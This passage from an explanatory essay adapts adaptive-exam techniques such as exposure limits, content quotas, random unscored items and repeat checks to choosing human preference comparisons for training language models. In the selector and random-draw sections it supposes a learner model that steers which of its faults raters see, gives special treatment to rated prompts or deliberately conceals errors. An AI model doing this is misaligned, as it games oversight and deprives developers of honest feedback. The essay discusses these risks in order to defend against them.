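The Sympson–Hetter method limits the use of popular questions but can't directly increase the use of neglected ones. With the 20% limit, 501 of the 700 questions in the 28-question simulation were each shown to fewer than 2% of candidates. Content balancing doesn't replace exposure control. *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999) used data from an earlier simulation of 20-question tests to calculate that, without either control, two candidates shared about 30% of their questions on average. Content balancing alone barely changed this figure, while adding a 20% exposure limit brought it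 below 10%.

### Which parts suit preference data?

Content balancing transfers well from exams, because a developer can set targets for topics as exam designers do. The random draw is probably the best version, since it keeps topics in the right proportions without giving raters a long run of one topic.

Exposure control transfers less directly, because a comparison usually goes to one rater or a few and leaks are not the main concern. A developer could instead limit the share of near-ties, of responses from one model, or of comparisons sent to any one rater. The K values would go out of date quickly, because a language model keeps writing new responses, while an exam has a fixed bank of calibrated questions. A simple maximum for each category would be easier to maintain.

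Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe another useful method, the progressive strategy, which makes selection mostly random at the start of a test, when the ability estimate is poor, and relies more on information later. A developer could draw 35% of the first 5,000 comparisons at random and 5% of the next 5,000, still 2,000 in total. But weights in the second half could then reach 20, so mistakes on rarely selected comparisons would count for more.

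The military exam also includes one unscored question in each adaptive test to collect data on new questions. The computer places it second, third or fourth at random so that candidates won't recognise it and will try as hard as usual. A developer can similarly mix random comparisons with selected ones. Drawing the random comparisons after the language model has written its responses also prevents the model from giving special treatment to the prompts that raters will see.

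### Quotas by topic and rater group

A random share of 2,000 comparisons would include only about 20 on a topic that makes up 1% of prompts. A developer who needs a precise estimate for such a topic can reserve labels for it and draw comparisons at random from within the topic.

Quotas can also limit how far a selection rule favours particular raters. In the earlier example, 30% of users preferred detailed answers but supplied only 5% of the labels because the rule assigned them lower reliability. A quota would give them 30% of the comparisons, to help the developer estimate the preferences of all users. If their reliability number is 0.5 and the majority's is 2, this reduces the average information per near-tie by about 25%, by the rule's own measure. The developer should also assign comparisons to the groups at random, since otherwise a difference between groups could reflect the questions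 each one received.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library for evaluating AI systems. GLIDE can allocate human labels among groups in proportion to group size, or give more to groups in which the model's own labels vary more. The second method can save human labels, but if the model gave the same wrong answer throughout a topic, its labels would not vary there and the topic would get too few human labels. A minimum quota for each group protects against this.

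Quotas work only for categories the developer has thought of, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten topics, five rater groups and four languages make 200 combinations, so 10,000 labels would give only 50 to each.

### A selector built and run apart from the learner

A learner has less control over which of its faults raters see if another system picks the comparisons. The developer can train this selector from a different base model, withhold the learner's uncertainty estimates from it, and use prompts written by users. The selector should also run where the learner can't read or change its choices.

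Some separation has a statistical justification even if the learner has no aims of its own. Zrnic and Candès recommend using different data to train the model that makes the predictions and the model that estimates its errors, because shared data can make the error estimates too optimistic.

A separate selector requires extra computation and may choose worse questions. Lin and colleagues found that the best comparisons for one model could be the worst for another. If each label from a separate selector were worth two random labels instead of three, the budget that includes 2,000 random labels would be worth 18,000 random labels instead of 26,000. This loss is much larger than the loss from choosing some comparisons at random, so a developer has more reason to accept it where deliberate concealment is a serious concern.

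Separation doesn't help with faults that both models share, and it doesn't stop the learner from influencing the comparisons through the responses it writes. The counterfactual remedy described earlier would go further, but it is much harder to carry out.

### Repeated questions

Developers can measure a rater's consistency by repeating some comparisons after a delay, with the two responses in the opposite order. This can show whether the comparisons the learner selects have made raters tired or careless, and whether raters tend to pick whichever response comes first.

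Near-ties are poor questions to repeat when checking whether raters are paying attention. Suppose an attentive rater prefers one response 60% of the time. That rater would give the same answer twice in 52% of cases, compared with about 51% for a rater who answers at random 40% of the time. Detecting that difference would take roughly 6,000 repeats. For an easy comparison, where an attentive rater prefers one response 90% of the time, the figures are 82% and 62%, and about 20 repeats would usually be enough to suggest a problem. A developer who sends raters mostly near-ties should therefore include some easy comparisons and repeat those.

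If 500 of the 8,000 selected labels went to repeats, the budget would fall from 26,000 to 24,500 at worst. The actual loss would be smaller, because a second answer provides some information about the preference.

A rater can pass a consistency check and still be wrong, for example by always picking the longer response or by accepting the same mistaken AI suggestion twice. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models raters who work with AI assistance. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the rater catches the mistake with probability q, the label is wrong with probability p(1 − q). With p = 10% and q = 80%, 2% of labels are wrong. If p rises to 40% on harder comparisons, 8% are wrong, or 20% if raters also catch only half of the mistakes. The paper proposes designing the selection rule and the raters' pay together, because the value of a label depends on the rater's effort.

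### What is already in use

Content balancing, exposure control and hidden unscored questions are established practice in adaptive exams. Testing sites throughout the United States use them, according to the military's bulletin. Arena applies recorded selection probabilities to live votes when it ranks language models. In schools, Digital Assess made its selection less adaptive to address inflated reliability, as Hamilton and Tawn note.

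The GLIDE library provides some of these methods for evaluating AI systems. Its active sampler passes each item's selection probability to the estimator, which corrects for it. Li and colleagues tested their mixture of random and selected labels on social science data, not on reward model training.

A separate selector and quotas for rater groups remain proposals for training language models on human comparisons. There is little public evidence about how AI laboratories choose comparisons for their commercial models, so it is unclear how many choose a share of comparisons at random or record selection probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that human feedback is often collected through adaptive querying, which makes records of the selection probabilities important for anyone who later reuses the data.
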